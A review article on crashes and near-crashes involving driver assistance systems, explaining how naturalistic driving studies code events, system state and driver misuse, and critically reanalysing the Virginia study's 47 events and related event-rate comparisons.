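# Safety-critical events with driver assistance systems: driver misuse, system limits and driver monitoring

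## Driver assistance, critical events and how studies code them

A driver assistance system controls a car's speed, steering or both while the driver remains responsible for the driving. Tesla's Autopilot is probably the best-known example. These systems cover long stretches of highway without incident, but occasionally a crash or near-crash happens because the car fails to slow for the vehicle ahead or drifts out of its lane, or because the driver isn't watching when they need to intervene. Researchers call both crashes and near-crashes safety-critical events.

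Researchers have yet to settle how often safety-critical events with driver assistance result from the limits of sensors and software, from drivers who text or let go of the wheel, or from both. All of the evidence, from in-car video to crash investigations, depends on earlier decisions about what counts as an event or as misuse, and when a system counts as on.

### The systems and the driver's part

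Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver can usually set that distance too, from one car length up to three or four (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019, *Understanding the Impact of Technology*). The main sensor is typically a forward-facing radar. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) examined five vehicle models from 2015 to 2017, and none had cruise control that responded directly to traffic in the next lane. Such a system does not respond to a car about to cut in until that car has started to move over.

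Carmakers sell two kinds of steering assistance under similar names. Lane keeping steers the car back when it begins to drift over a lane marking, and usually comes with a lane departure warning. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Both depend on a camera that tracks the painted lines. Russell and colleagues told the drivers in their study to expect trouble in heavy rain, snow, fog and glare, on curvy roads, and where the lane markings had faded.

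Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead or closing on it too fast. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a frontal crash looks imminent. Both work whether or not the driver has switched on cruise control or steering assistance.

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale of driving automation levels that the industry uses. A system with sustained control of either speed or steering is Level 1, and one with sustained control of both together is Level 2, or partial automation. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes emergency braking and lane keeping from the scale because they do not control the car on a sustained basis. Strictly, adaptive cruise control therefore has to be combined with lane centering, rather than lane keeping, to count as Level 2.

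The research applies this distinction less strictly. Dunn and colleagues note it but group the two kinds of steering together because their cars had a mixture. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences* (Kim, Song and Doerzaph, 2020) counts even reactive lane keeping as Level 1. This affects how to read both studies' results, because when a driver lets go of the wheel, lane centering keeps the car in the middle of the lane for a while, whereas lane keeping lets it drift until it reaches a line and only then nudges it.

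According to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's summary chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a person using a Level 2 system is driving even with both feet off the pedals and no hand steering. They must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The levels are based on the role that the system's design assigns to the person, so someone who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under SAE's definition. This establishes who had the duty to watch the road, but not why a particular crash happened.

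### From recording to event

A naturalistic driving study uses cameras and sensors in ordinary drivers' cars to record their driving for weeks or months. Two such studies by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) supply much of the evidence on partial automation. In one, which Dunn and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used, 50 people around Washington, D.C., drove their own cars for about a year. In the other, which Russell and colleagues ran, 120 people each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. The recorders filmed the road, the driver's face, hands and feet, and the instrument panel, and logged speed, acceleration, braking and GPS position. The cars in both studies were from model years 2014 to 2017. VTTI has since gathered a newer dataset because the systems differ widely between makes and have spread beyond luxury cars.

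The 50 drivers covered an estimated 684,931 miles, far more than anyone can watch. So the search begins with an algorithm that scans the sensor data for abrupt movements, or kinematic triggers. Typical thresholds are those of SHRP 2, a study that recorded about 3,400 American drivers between 2010 and 2013:

- braking at 0.65 g or harder on any road, or 0.3 g on a freeway (1 g is the acceleration of gravity, so 0.65 g is close to an emergency stop);
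- sideways acceleration of at least 0.75 g for a fifth of a second;
- a yaw rate, meaning the speed at which the car's nose turns, that swings from 8 degrees per second one way to 8 degrees per second the other way within 0.75 seconds, at 30 mph or more.

Russell and colleagues also searched for lane departures. A departure can be gentle, so the car's position relative to the lane markings is a better indicator than the force of the movement.

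SHRP 2 set its trigger thresholds low enough to miss few events, which produced many false alarms. Reviewers confirmed a real conflict in 22% of the cases flagged by the 0.65 g braking trigger, 8% for freeway braking and 3% for yaw. The team still expected that many near-crashes remained undetected. The method is biased towards violent vehicle movements, which is a particular problem for studying driver assistance. If cruise control fails to slow the car and an alert driver brakes smoothly in good time, no trigger fires and the system's failure is not counted.

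People then watch the video. ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, argues in its vocabulary for these studies that trained coders have to review the footage by hand, using the same protocols across studies, because human error and interpretation can affect the results. VTTI's coders work from a long manual, the *Researcher Dictionary for Video Reduction Data* (2015), which even describes how to determine the start and end of each distracting activity. Their reference point is the precipitating event, which starts the conflict, such as the car ahead braking. When SHRP 2 gave its coders the same event twice, they repeated about 91% of their answers overall, but fewer than 80% on the precipitating event.

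Studies sort confirmed events into classes by outcome. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) summarizes the crash levels and the near-crash definition used below. The mildest class comes from SHRP 2.

| Class | What puts an event in it |
|---|---|
| Crash, level 1 | Airbag deployment, injury that warrants a doctor's visit, rollover, towing, or a very hard impact |
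| Crash, level 2 | Roughly $1,500 of damage or more; most collisions with large animals and signs |
| Crash, level 3 | Contact or a road departure with little or no damage |
| Crash, level 4 | A tyre strike with little or no risk, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn |
| Near-crash | No contact, but someone has to brake, steer or accelerate rapidly to avoid it |
| Crash-relevant conflict | An evasive manoeuvre more urgent than normal driving but short of rapid |

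SHRP 2 defines "crash" much more broadly than police records do, and includes events in which a single tyre unintentionally leaves the paved surface. Of its roughly 1,540 crashes, 637 were level 4 tyre strikes and 112 were level 1, the most severe category.

### Near-crashes in place of crashes

Crashes are too rare to analyse on their own in studies of this size. Over 216,585 miles, Russell and colleagues recorded five crashes, none with an injury or visible damage, and 66 near-crashes, which provided nearly all the events available for comparison.

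The case for using near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes goes back to 2010 work by Guo and colleagues, which McClafferty and Walker summarise. Crashes and near-crashes appear to have similar causes, and their frequencies rise and fall together. Any bias from near-crashes is consistent, so analysts can allow for it. Including near-crashes also increases the number of events, which makes the estimates considerably more precise.

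The main objection is that near-crashes vary widely. There is no impact to measure, and the evasive manoeuvre is a poor substitute because drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to. If a nervous driver brakes hard in a mild conflict, coders may count a near-crash that they would not have counted with a calmer driver. McClafferty and Walker tried to reduce the problem with a four-level severity scale based on relative speed, time to collision and the type of conflict. Reference materials and training made their raters more consistent.

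Guo and colleagues used data from before partial automation reached the market. If driver assistance changes how late drivers notice a hazard, it could also change how many near-crashes turn into crashes, and the earlier relationship between the two would then no longer hold. Near-crash rates with assistance on are therefore useful, but only indicative.

### Whether the system was on

In the study of privately owned cars, the researchers had limited access to the manufacturers' data on the vehicle network, so they filmed the instrument panel. They trained a neural network to recognise the icons that show whether cruise control and steering assistance are active, available or off. Each make and model needed its own set of training images. Dunn and colleagues dropped six vehicles because the neural network performed poorly on them, typically where several icons appeared in the same place or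 where their size or style made them hard to classify.

Kim and colleagues also manually checked the system's state for every event, using the video and motion data. This is impractical for hundreds of hours of ordinary driving, so the totals of time spent with assistance on rely more on the algorithm. The system state recorded for the events is therefore more reliable than those totals.

Even when coders can tell exactly when a system was on or off, they need to choose a time window for counting it as in use. Pressing the brake pedal overrides adaptive cruise control, so a system that was running as trouble developed may well be off at impact. Russell and colleagues used a window from 10 seconds before the precipitating event to 5 seconds after the event ended, while US federal crash-reporting rules use the 30 seconds before the crash. A wide window includes cases where the system disengaged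 just before the crash, but also cases where it played no part.

Russell and colleagues list one crash with both speed and steering control active, and it is hard to see how partial automation contributed to it. The driver tried to enter a toll lane through an entrance reserved for buses and hit the gate at low speed. Both systems had been on at some point in the window, but the driver had already overridden them by braking. The driver was not distracted and did not have hands off the wheel.

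### What the system did and what the driver was doing

Once the coder knows that a system was on, the coder must then determine whether it was designed for this kind of threat. Lane keeping alone, for example, will not prevent a rear-end collision, and cruise control alone will not keep the car in its lane. Kim and colleagues separate out such cases, along with those in which the driver had already switched the system off and those in which it issued an alert or took control. They call the remaining cases silent failures, in which the active system was expected to prevent the event but did not, and gave no warning. These made up about 13% of their events with assistance on.

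Whether an event is coded as a silent failure can depend on how the coder interprets "expected". Kim and colleagues note that many adaptive cruise control systems are not designed to respond to a vehicle that is already stationary. If such a system does not respond to a stopped car, a coder who judges it by its design would not call this a silent failure, but one who judges it by what an ordinary owner would expect probably would. The driver's experience and the braking distance are the same under either classification.

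Attention is harder still to code. Coders can log where the driver's eyes point in each frame and classify the glances. Russell and colleagues count glances at the mirrors and side windows as on-road, and glances at the phone, the passenger and the instrument panel as off-road. Coders can also note secondary tasks, meaning anything other than driving, such as talking to a passenger or texting. Kim and colleagues recorded every such task in the 5 seconds before an event began, but note that the task did not necessarily contribute to the event. A driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about work will appear attentive on video.

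### Misuse and honest misunderstanding

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the standard terms for studying automation in 1997. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off, *misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it where it would help. *Abuse* is when designers automate a function without regard for the effect on the human operator. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, links misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little. She also distinguishes disuse, which tends to last, from switching a system off, which a driver may do without rejecting the technology, for example by braking when a truck edges into the lane.

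Engineers define misuse more broadly. ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. According to *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025), the standard defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer did not intend. Misuse is foreseeable if someone who knows the system and how drivers behave would anticipate it. Manufacturers have to look for foreseeable misuse and reduce the risk from it.

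Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, describe how the standard further divides misuse into direct and indirect. Direct misuse, such as overconfidence in the system or misunderstanding what it can do, can trigger hazardous behaviour in the system itself. Indirect misuse, such as fatigue or distraction by a phone, does not cause the system's behaviour but makes the driver less able to control the situation or makes the accident worse.

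By this standard, an honest mistake about the system is a form of misuse. A coding scheme based on the owner's manual may not count it as one. For example, a driver on a clear highway, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, might wait half a second too long because they mistakenly believe that cruise control will brake for a merging car. Kim and colleagues' scheme would code that as intended use. It would code texting as unintended use, even if the driver knows the system's limits. A driver who lets go of the wheel because they believe the system is hands-free looks the same on video as one who does so out of bravado.

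Cameras record a driver's conduct but not the beliefs behind it, so it seems cleaner to use "misuse" for any conduct that goes against the manual and to treat misunderstanding as one possible reason for it. The remedies also differ. A gaze-based alert might bring a texting driver's eyes back to the road, but it would not help an attentive driver who waited too long to intervene.

Researchers define misuse differently. Kim and colleagues count using assistance with hands off the wheel, in bad weather, on roads other than highways and limited-access roads, or while doing any secondary task. By that definition, they found misuse in 57% of events with assistance on. Russell and colleagues count use with hands off the wheel, in rain, or on roads other than interstates and divided highways, but they exclude secondary tasks. They found improper use in 247 of 1,295 samples (19%) of ordinary driving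 with both systems active. The two percentages are not comparable because the definitions differ and one covers events while the other covers ordinary driving.

### Exposure and baselines

A share of events means little without knowing how much driving produced it. Russell and colleagues counted 71 crashes and near-crashes, of which 13 (18%) happened with both speed and steering control active. Drivers had both active for 32% of all miles driven. On these figures, partial automation looks safe, with little more than half the events expected from its mileage.

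But the apparent benefit came from comparing highways with city streets. Of the 71 events, 40 happened below 40 mph with both systems off, in conditions where drivers mostly could not have used the steering assistance. If that slow driving is excluded, driving with both systems active accounts for 13 of the remaining 31 events (42%) and 43% of the miles. The rate per 1,000 miles was 0.18 with both systems active, 0.22 with one active and 0.16 with neither, and these differences were not statistically significant.

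Miles or hours of this kind measure exposure. The equivalent for driver behaviour is a baseline sample, a short stretch of uneventful driving that coders treat in the same way as an event. If they find a secondary task in 30 of 50 events, the odds are 30 to 20, or 1.5. If they also find one in 300 of 500 baseline samples, the odds are again 1.5. The odds ratio is then 1, so secondary tasks are no more common before events than in uneventful driving. If only 150 of the 500 baseline samples contained a secondary task, the odds ratio would be 3.5, and the same 30 events would suggest a strong association between secondary tasks and events.

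How researchers choose the baseline determines what they can learn from it. For the privately owned cars, Dunn and colleagues matched each 10-second stretch driven with a system on to another in which the same driver had the system available but off. They also matched the pairs on weekday or weekend, time of day, and speed to within 5 mph. This removes many differences between drivers and between roads, but the sample no longer represents driving as a whole, so it cannot show how common a behaviour is overall. SHRP 2 instead drew 20,000 baselines at random, in proportion to each person's driving time. This kind of sample shows how common a behaviour is, but estimates of danger based on it are more prone to bias.

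The 57% figure for misuse should also be compared with a baseline. Russell and colleagues found a secondary task, most often talking to a passenger, in about 60% of their samples of ordinary driving with both systems active. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, at least 60% of these uneventful samples would have counted as misuse. The comparison is rough, because the drivers were different people and a 15-second sample captures more tasks than a 5-second look back, but it shows that the 57% figure alone is not evidence that misuse causes events.

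## The Virginia study of 47 events with assistance on

Of the 235 events in Kim and colleagues' study, 47 (20%) happened with assistance on. Of those 47, 27 (57%) involved misuse and six (13%) were silent failures, so both percentages are based on small counts.

### Early systems in their owners' hands

VTTI recorded the 50 privately owned cars around Washington, D.C., between November 2016 and June 2018. According to Dunn and colleagues, who worked with 30 of the 50 drivers, volunteers needed a car with at least adaptive cruise control and had to drive two or three days a week on Interstate 66, Interstate 495, US Route 29 or US Route 50. VTTI paid them $300 a month. It gave them no training because it assumed owners would drive as they normally did. When they enrolled, the drivers said they knew and trusted the systems in their cars. People who have chosen this technology and like it may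 use it differently from people who find it in a rental car.

Of the 30 cars that Dunn and colleagues list, 12 were Teslas. The rest were Hondas, Acuras, Hyundais, Fords, a Chrysler and a Jeep. Depending on the model, the minimum speed was 16 to 25 mph for cruise control and 30 to 45 mph for steering assistance.

Kim and colleagues used a larger group, excluding only six of the 50 drivers because of data quality. They describe the cars as early production vehicles, so their findings about system failures apply to sensors and software from about ten years ago. A current car might handle some of the same situations without trouble.

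### What the systems did in the 47 events

The search for abrupt movements, followed by video review, found 235 events among the 44 drivers. The public dataset's record, Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *The Virginia Connected Corridor 50 Elite Vehicle Naturalistic Driving Study* (2020), lists 223 and does not explain the difference. The difference has little effect on the share of events with assistance on, since 47 is 20% of 235 and 21% of 223.

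Cruise control was on in 40 of the 47 events and steering assistance in 24. Those figures add up to 64, so both systems must have been on in 17 events, cruise control alone in 23 and steering assistance alone in seven. Only 36% of the events involved partial automation, even on the loose definition that includes lane keeping. Kim and colleagues do not report misuse or silent failures separately for those 17 events, so their percentages apply to driver assistance in general, not specifically to partial automation.

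The study's main table sorts the events by what the system did (columns) and how the driver was using it (rows). Four of the rows list types of misuse, and one event can appear in several of them.

| | System acted or warned | Driver had switched it off | Threat outside its design | Silent failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 20 (42.6%) |
| **Misuse** | 9 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 27 (57.4%) |
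| Secondary task | 7 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Unsuitable road | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Hands off the wheel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bad weather | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All events** | 14 (29.8%) | 20 (42.6%) | 7 (14.9%) | 6 (12.8%) | 47 |

The entries in the row for secondary tasks add up to 23, but Kim and colleagues give the total as 24 and describe the tasks as present in slightly over half of the events, which fits 24. The calculations below use 24, and using 23 would not change any of them much.

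For the 14 events in which the system acted or warned, the table does not separate warnings from braking or steering, or show which warning the driver received. Some of the alerts may have had little to do with the threat, because the software that read the instrument panel was set to detect prompts to hold the wheel as well as collision and lane warnings. Forward collision warning also works with cruise control off, so it would presumably have sounded in some of these events anyway.

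In all 20 events in which the driver switched off cruise control, they did so after another vehicle, usually a slower one, started to move in from the next lane. These cut-ins make up half of the 40 events with cruise control on. Kim and colleagues think that cruise control either was not designed to detect a vehicle that was still changing lanes or could not do so. Every driver avoided a collision.

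It is hard to assign blame for a cut-in. Another driver's manoeuvre started the conflict, and a driver without cruise control would also have had to brake. Cruise control could have made matters worse if the driver first waited to see whether it would respond, but a camera does not record that kind of waiting. Because the driver intervened first, nobody can tell what the system would have done with another second. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the 188 events in manual driving were also cut-ins. A share much lower than 20 in 47 would suggest that cruise control turns ordinary cut-ins into near-crashes.

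The seven threats outside the system's design are easier to interpret. The driver was handling the relevant task, either steering or speed control, without assistance, so these events resemble manual driving more than a failure of automation.

Kim and colleagues conclude that in 41 of the 47 events, the assistance helped to prevent a collision or at least did no harm. This is generous, because the 41 are all the events other than silent failures. The system did something in 14 of them. In the other 27, it either had the wrong function for the threat or was off by the time it was needed. It may have done harm in the 20 cut-ins if drivers waited for it to respond, and nobody knows whether they did.

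### What makes up the 57%

Drivers were engaged in secondary tasks in 24 of the 27 misuse events. The other three types of misuse (hands off the wheel, an unsuitable road and bad weather) were recorded 12 times in total, but one event can involve more than one type. Working through the table column by column puts the number of events involving these three types between seven and 12. For example, among the events where the system acted or warned, three were on unsuitable roads, two involved hands off the wheel and one was in bad weather, which makes between three and six events. Only three or four events involved misuse without a secondary task.

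If the definition of misuse excluded secondary tasks, the figure would fall from 57% to between 15% and 26%. This narrower definition is close to that of Russell and colleagues, who found improper use in 19% of ordinary driving. The comparison is loose because the drivers and cars were different, and Russell and colleagues looked only at driving with both systems on. Still, it gives no reason to think that letting go of the wheel or using assistance on the wrong road was much more common before a near-crash than in uneventful driving.

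Kim and colleagues found that drivers were doing a secondary task in 51% of events with assistance on, compared with 43.6% of the 188 manual driving events. They suggest that the higher rate is to be expected, since a driver with less to do has more opportunity for other things.

But the gap of 7.5 percentage points is well within sampling error. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 9 points lower with assistance on to 23 points higher. The estimated odds ratio is 1.35, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6. Dunn and colleagues found the opposite in their 30 drivers from the same study, who were doing a secondary task in 31% of events with assistance on and 46% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant either.

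Even a clear gap would not show that the tasks caused the events, since drivers may do more secondary tasks whenever assistance is on. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out because their analysis included no baseline samples.

The coding rule adds to the problem, because any task in the last 5 seconds counted, whether or not it contributed to the event. A driver who adjusted the radio, looked up and then dealt with a car cutting in would count as misusing the system. This may have happened fairly often, because 12 of the 24 events with a secondary task were cut-ins in which the driver noticed the other vehicle and took over from cruise control. The task may have delayed some of these drivers. Kim and colleagues write that all the drivers responded properly, but they give no reaction times or glance data that would show a delay.

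Taking hands off the wheel is the only type of misuse that looks more common with assistance on. It appears in five of the 47 events (10.6%), compared with six of the 188 in manual driving (3.2%). If assistance made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20. That is weak evidence, and moving one of the five events to another category would leave a gap that chance could easily explain. Steering assistance very likely leads some people to let go of the wheel, but that does not show that it led to any of these five near-crashes. In two of them the system acted or warned, in two the driver had already switched it off, and one was a silent failure.

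### Silent failures

Six of the 47 events (12.8%) were silent failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 25%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every event as independent. In the subset that Dunn and colleagues studied, drivers averaged 1.5 events with assistance on, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so a few drivers must have contributed a large share. Several events could have the same cause if one driver's car had a badly aligned sensor or one driver took the same difficult stretch of road every day.

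For the silent failure rate, the choice of denominator matters more than the interval. In 27 of the 47 events, the system had no real chance to fail silently, because the driver had already switched it off or it lacked the function needed for the threat. In the other 20, the system was on, had the relevant function and could have responded. It acted or warned in 14 of these and did nothing in six, which gives a silent failure rate of 30%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%.

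The system failed silently in 13% of near-crashes with assistance on. Among conflicts of the right kind in which the driver had not yet taken over, it stayed silent in 30%. Neither percentage is a failure rate for everyday driving, because the sample leaves out most of the system's successes and the failures that drivers corrected gently. When cruise control slowed the car smoothly behind a queue, for example, no near-crash occurred, so nothing entered the data.

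The system gave no alert and took no action in 33 of the 47 events (70%). These events can't all be attributed to technical limits, because they include the cut-ins where the driver acted first. Still, the 13% figure alone understates how often the assistance was of no use. In 26 events (55%), the cut-ins and the silent failures combined, the car faced a threat that an ordinary owner might expect cruise control or steering assistance to handle.

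Misuse and a lack of response from the system often occurred together. Regrouping the table gives four combinations:

| | System gave no response | System acted or warned |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | 18 | 9 |
| **Intended use** | 15 | 5 |

The table gives no sign that misuse and a lack of response occurred together more often than chance would predict. Misuse was present in 57% of the events and a lack of response in 70%, so if the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 19 events. Both were present in 18. Although this is the largest group, its size does not support the view that distraction and technical limits combine to produce near-crashes.

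The silent failures alone support the same conclusion, since three happened during misuse and three during intended use. In the three during intended use, the driver had hands on the wheel, was on a suitable road in decent weather, and was doing nothing else that the coders could see, yet a near-crash developed without a warning from the system. The three during misuse all involved a secondary task. Safety researchers worry most about this combination, in which the system fails to respond while the driver is busy with something else. Three such near-crashes among 44 drivers in a year are too few to estimate a rate, and Kim and colleagues do not describe them individually.

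### The 20% share and the seven crashes

Kim and colleagues found that assistance was on in 20% of events, which they call comparable to Dunn and colleagues' estimate that drivers had it on for 24% of their driving time. A reader might infer that assistance is slightly protective, since it accounts for a smaller share of events than of driving time.

The data don't support that inference. If assistance made no difference, 24% of driving time would lead to about 56 of the 235 events, compared with the 47 observed. The confidence interval for the 20% runs from 15% to 26%, so it includes 24%. The percentages also come from different groups of people, because the time estimate covers only 30 drivers. (It is based on 12,619 hours of driving. Kim and colleagues give the total as 421 hours, which is in fact the average per driver.)

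For those 30 drivers, the share of events with assistance on can be compared directly with the share of time, and the comparison gives the opposite result. Dunn and colleagues counted 45 events with assistance on out of 147 whose system state they could determine, or 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the 47 that Kim and colleagues found in a larger group of 44 drivers. If that group includes all 30 drivers and both counts are correct, the other 14 drivers had 76 events, at most two of them with assistance on.

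A more likely explanation is that some events changed category when Kim and colleagues checked the system state by hand. The figures for individual systems support this. Dunn and colleagues counted 13 events with cruise control alone and nine with steering assistance alone, which leaves 23 with both. Kim and colleagues counted only 17 with both, from more drivers, so at least six events must have moved to a different category. The estimate that assistance was on for 24% of driving time still relies on the algorithm. If the algorithm tended to classify assistance as on when it was off, the 24% would be too high as well, and the true shares of events and time could be closer together or further apart than they look.

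The comparison also mixes different kinds of driving, as the raw mileage shares in Russell and colleagues' data did. The 76% of time without assistance includes driving on city streets and in car parks where the cars were often moving too slowly for the systems to engage.

All seven crashes in the study happened during manual driving. If crashes were equally likely per hour with assistance on or off, each would have a 76% chance of happening during manual driving, and the chance that all seven did would be about 15% (0.76^7). The result is also compatible with a true share of crashes during assistance as high as 35%. Seven crashes are therefore too few to tell whether assistance has a large safety benefit, no benefit, or even some added risk.

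### What the drivers reported

At the end of the year, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their cars. The percentages Kim and colleagues report are consistent with 43 respondents, so each person accounts for a little over two percentage points.

| Share of drivers who | Adaptive cruise control | Steering assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Found it easy to use | 95% | 81% |
| Thought that it performed as expected | 93% | 65% |
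| Thought it effective at preventing crashes | 86% | 42% |
| Felt more comfortable with secondary tasks when it was on | 49% | 35% |
| Often switched it off manually | 28% | 23% |

About half of the drivers felt more comfortable doing something else while cruise control was on. This is the study's most direct evidence of overreliance because it concerns the drivers' attitudes, not just what they were doing before an event. Kim and colleagues call it a potentially dangerous side effect and recommend that designers account for overconfidence, for example with alerts that adapt to both the driver's state and the urgency of the situation.

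The wording of the question limits what the answers can show. Its examples of secondary tasks were tuning the radio and dialling a phone, which take a driver's eyes off the road for very different lengths of time. A driver who felt relaxed about changing the station would have given the same answer as one who felt relaxed about making a call. The scale also ran from 1 for extremely comfortable to 5 for extremely uncomfortable, while the questions on ease of use, performance and effectiveness put the favourable answer at 5, so a driver who filled in the form quickly could have ticked the wrong end.

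Kim and colleagues also write that the more positive participants were about the systems, the more comfortable they felt with secondary tasks. The percentages show only that drivers as a group rated cruise control more highly than steering assistance, and that more of them felt comfortable with secondary tasks while using it. Kim and colleagues do not report a correlation between each person's answers, which would be needed to tell whether the individual drivers who rated cruise control most highly were also the most willing to pick up a phone.

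The open-ended questions included why drivers switched cruise control off and what concerns they would raise with a design team. Two researchers independently sorted the answers by what the system had done and by situation, such as a slow or stopped vehicle ahead, a cut-in, a hill or a curve. They then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The most frequent complaint, from 23% of participants, was that cruise control braked too little when another vehicle cut in. Another 14% had seen it disengage by itself when approaching a vehicle already stopped in traffic, and 14% found it too slow to accelerate once the traffic cleared. Fewer reported that it failed to detect the vehicle ahead (7%) or braked with nothing in front (2.5%). For steering assistance, the main complaints on Kim and colleagues' project page were that it often disengaged where lane markings were blurred (14%)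 and had difficulty with curves (9%).

These percentages include only the drivers who thought to mention a problem, so they are minimum figures for how many had experienced it. They are most useful as a check on the video evidence. Cut-ins were both the most common type of event with assistance on and the drivers' most common complaint. The video search misses gentle corrections, while the questionnaire depends on memory. Because the two sources have different limitations, their agreement makes it fairly safe to conclude that cut-ins were a real weakness of cruise control in these cars.

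It is less clear whether the drivers misunderstood this weakness. Kim and colleagues suggest that a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do may have made some cut-ins more severe. Yet 93% of the drivers thought cruise control performed as they expected, and the driver took over in all 20 cut-ins. After months of commuting on the same busy roads, many owners had probably learned that cruise control reacts late to merging cars and had got used to stepping in. A driver in their first week with the car might well respond differently.

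Drivers complained about stopped vehicles and blurred lane markings, but neither appears in the breakdown of events. They may be among the six silent failures, which Kim and colleagues do not describe. They may also have led mainly to corrections too gentle for the search to detect.

### From "unintended use" to "ineffective use"

Kim and colleagues use the term "unintended use" in the table and most of the text, but in the abstract and on the project page they write that people "misused" the systems in 57% of events. Both summaries list secondary tasks, roads other than highways and hands off the wheel together as examples. Readers of the abstract alone cannot tell that 24 of the 27 cases involved a secondary task, or that the task did not have to contribute to the event. The 2021 journal version, listed in the references of *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial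 driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), is titled *Is driving automation used as intended?*, which also puts the driver's conduct first.

The wording changed again when other researchers cited the Virginia study. Le Page, Millar and colleagues repeat all three percentages in *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, an article on their June 2020 survey of American drivers, but do not mention the 20 cut-ins. They write that 57% of the events with assistance on involved people "ineffectively using" it. They acknowledge technical problems, such as steering assistance that disengages at blurred lane markings, but take the Virginia study as evidence that human factors are one of the main challenges to using these systems safely.

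"Ineffective" is a stronger claim than "unintended" because it implies that the assistance would have worked better if the driver had used it properly. For most secondary tasks there is no obvious way this could be true, because a conversation or a phone call doesn't affect what the radar detects. The counts don't support it either, since the system acted or warned in nine of the 27 events with misuse (33%) and in five of the 20 with intended use (25%).

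## Other naturalistic studies: event rates and driver attention

Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the drivers in their 47 events were busier than usual, because they had no samples of uneventful driving. Dunn and colleagues collected such samples from 30 of the same 50 owners. They also reanalysed data from the four-week loans that Russell and colleagues had studied, to compare the owners, who drove their own cars for a year, with borrowers, who were mostly new to the technology. The two groups behaved quite differently. Other researchers have since followed new users for a month or two to see how their attention changes.

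### Event rates among owners and borrowers

The owners had 45 events in 166,023 minutes with at least one system on, and 102 in 531,644 minutes with none on. That is one event every 61 hours with assistance and one every 87 hours without, so the pooled rate was 41% higher with assistance. Dunn and colleagues calculated a rate for each driver and averaged those, which gave 0.23 events per 1,000 minutes with assistance and 0.20 without. Using a model that accounts for one driver having several events, they found no significant difference (p = 0.30).

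The two calculations differ because averaging gives every driver equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to the drivers who used assistance most. Those drivers had above-average event rates with assistance on. One driver had about 1.3 events per 1,000 minutes with assistance and 0.1 without. Both calculations omit another 12 events because the researchers could not determine whether a system was on. The pooled excess would fall from 41% to 26% if all 12 happened in manual driving, and rise to 79% if all 12 happened with assistance on.

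The rates could still have differed, even though the difference was not statistically significant. Even if every event is treated as independent, the pooled data fit anything from no difference to a doubling, and the real uncertainty is greater because a few drivers had so many of the events. Events with assistance on also happened more often on motorways and similar controlled-access roads (78%) than events in which the driver had a system available but off (53%).

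The two research teams studied the same 120 borrowers and the same 71 events but reached different conclusions. Dunn and colleagues found that the event rate was twice as high with assistance on, at 0.20 per 1,000 minutes compared with 0.10 (p = 0.04). Russell and colleagues found no relation between event rate and the use of assistance (p = 0.68).

One reason is that Dunn and colleagues dropped 17 events because they could not determine the state of the systems. Russell and colleagues had counted 13 events with both systems on, 11 with one on and 47 with neither. Dunn and colleagues counted 13, 11 and 30, so all 17 dropped events came from the group without assistance. They kept the driving time in the calculation, so the manual event rate fell by more than a third.

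The other reason is speed. Dunn and colleagues counted events per minute at all speeds, while Russell and colleagues counted them per mile above 40 mph. Combining the two studies' totals gives the borrowed cars an average speed of about 62 mph with assistance on and 19 mph without, including time stopped in traffic. A minute with assistance on therefore covered about three times as much road as a minute without it. The table shows how much these choices matter; the middle two rows are recalculated from the published counts.

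| How the borrowers' events are counted | Events | Rate with assistance on | Rate without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 minutes, all speeds (Dunn and colleagues) | 54 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the 17 dropped events restored | 71 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Per 1,000 miles, all speeds | 71 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Per 1,000 miles, above 40 mph without assistance (Russell and colleagues) | 31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

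Depending on the comparison, the same 24 events with assistance on can suggest that assistance doubles the event rate or more than halves it. The last row is the fairest comparison because it leaves out slow city driving. But it relies on only seven events in manual driving, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2.8. Dunn and colleagues' significant result should carry little weight, since restoring the 17 events leaves a difference that chance could easily explain. Russell and colleagues' finding of no relation is also weak evidence, because their data could have revealed only a very large effect.

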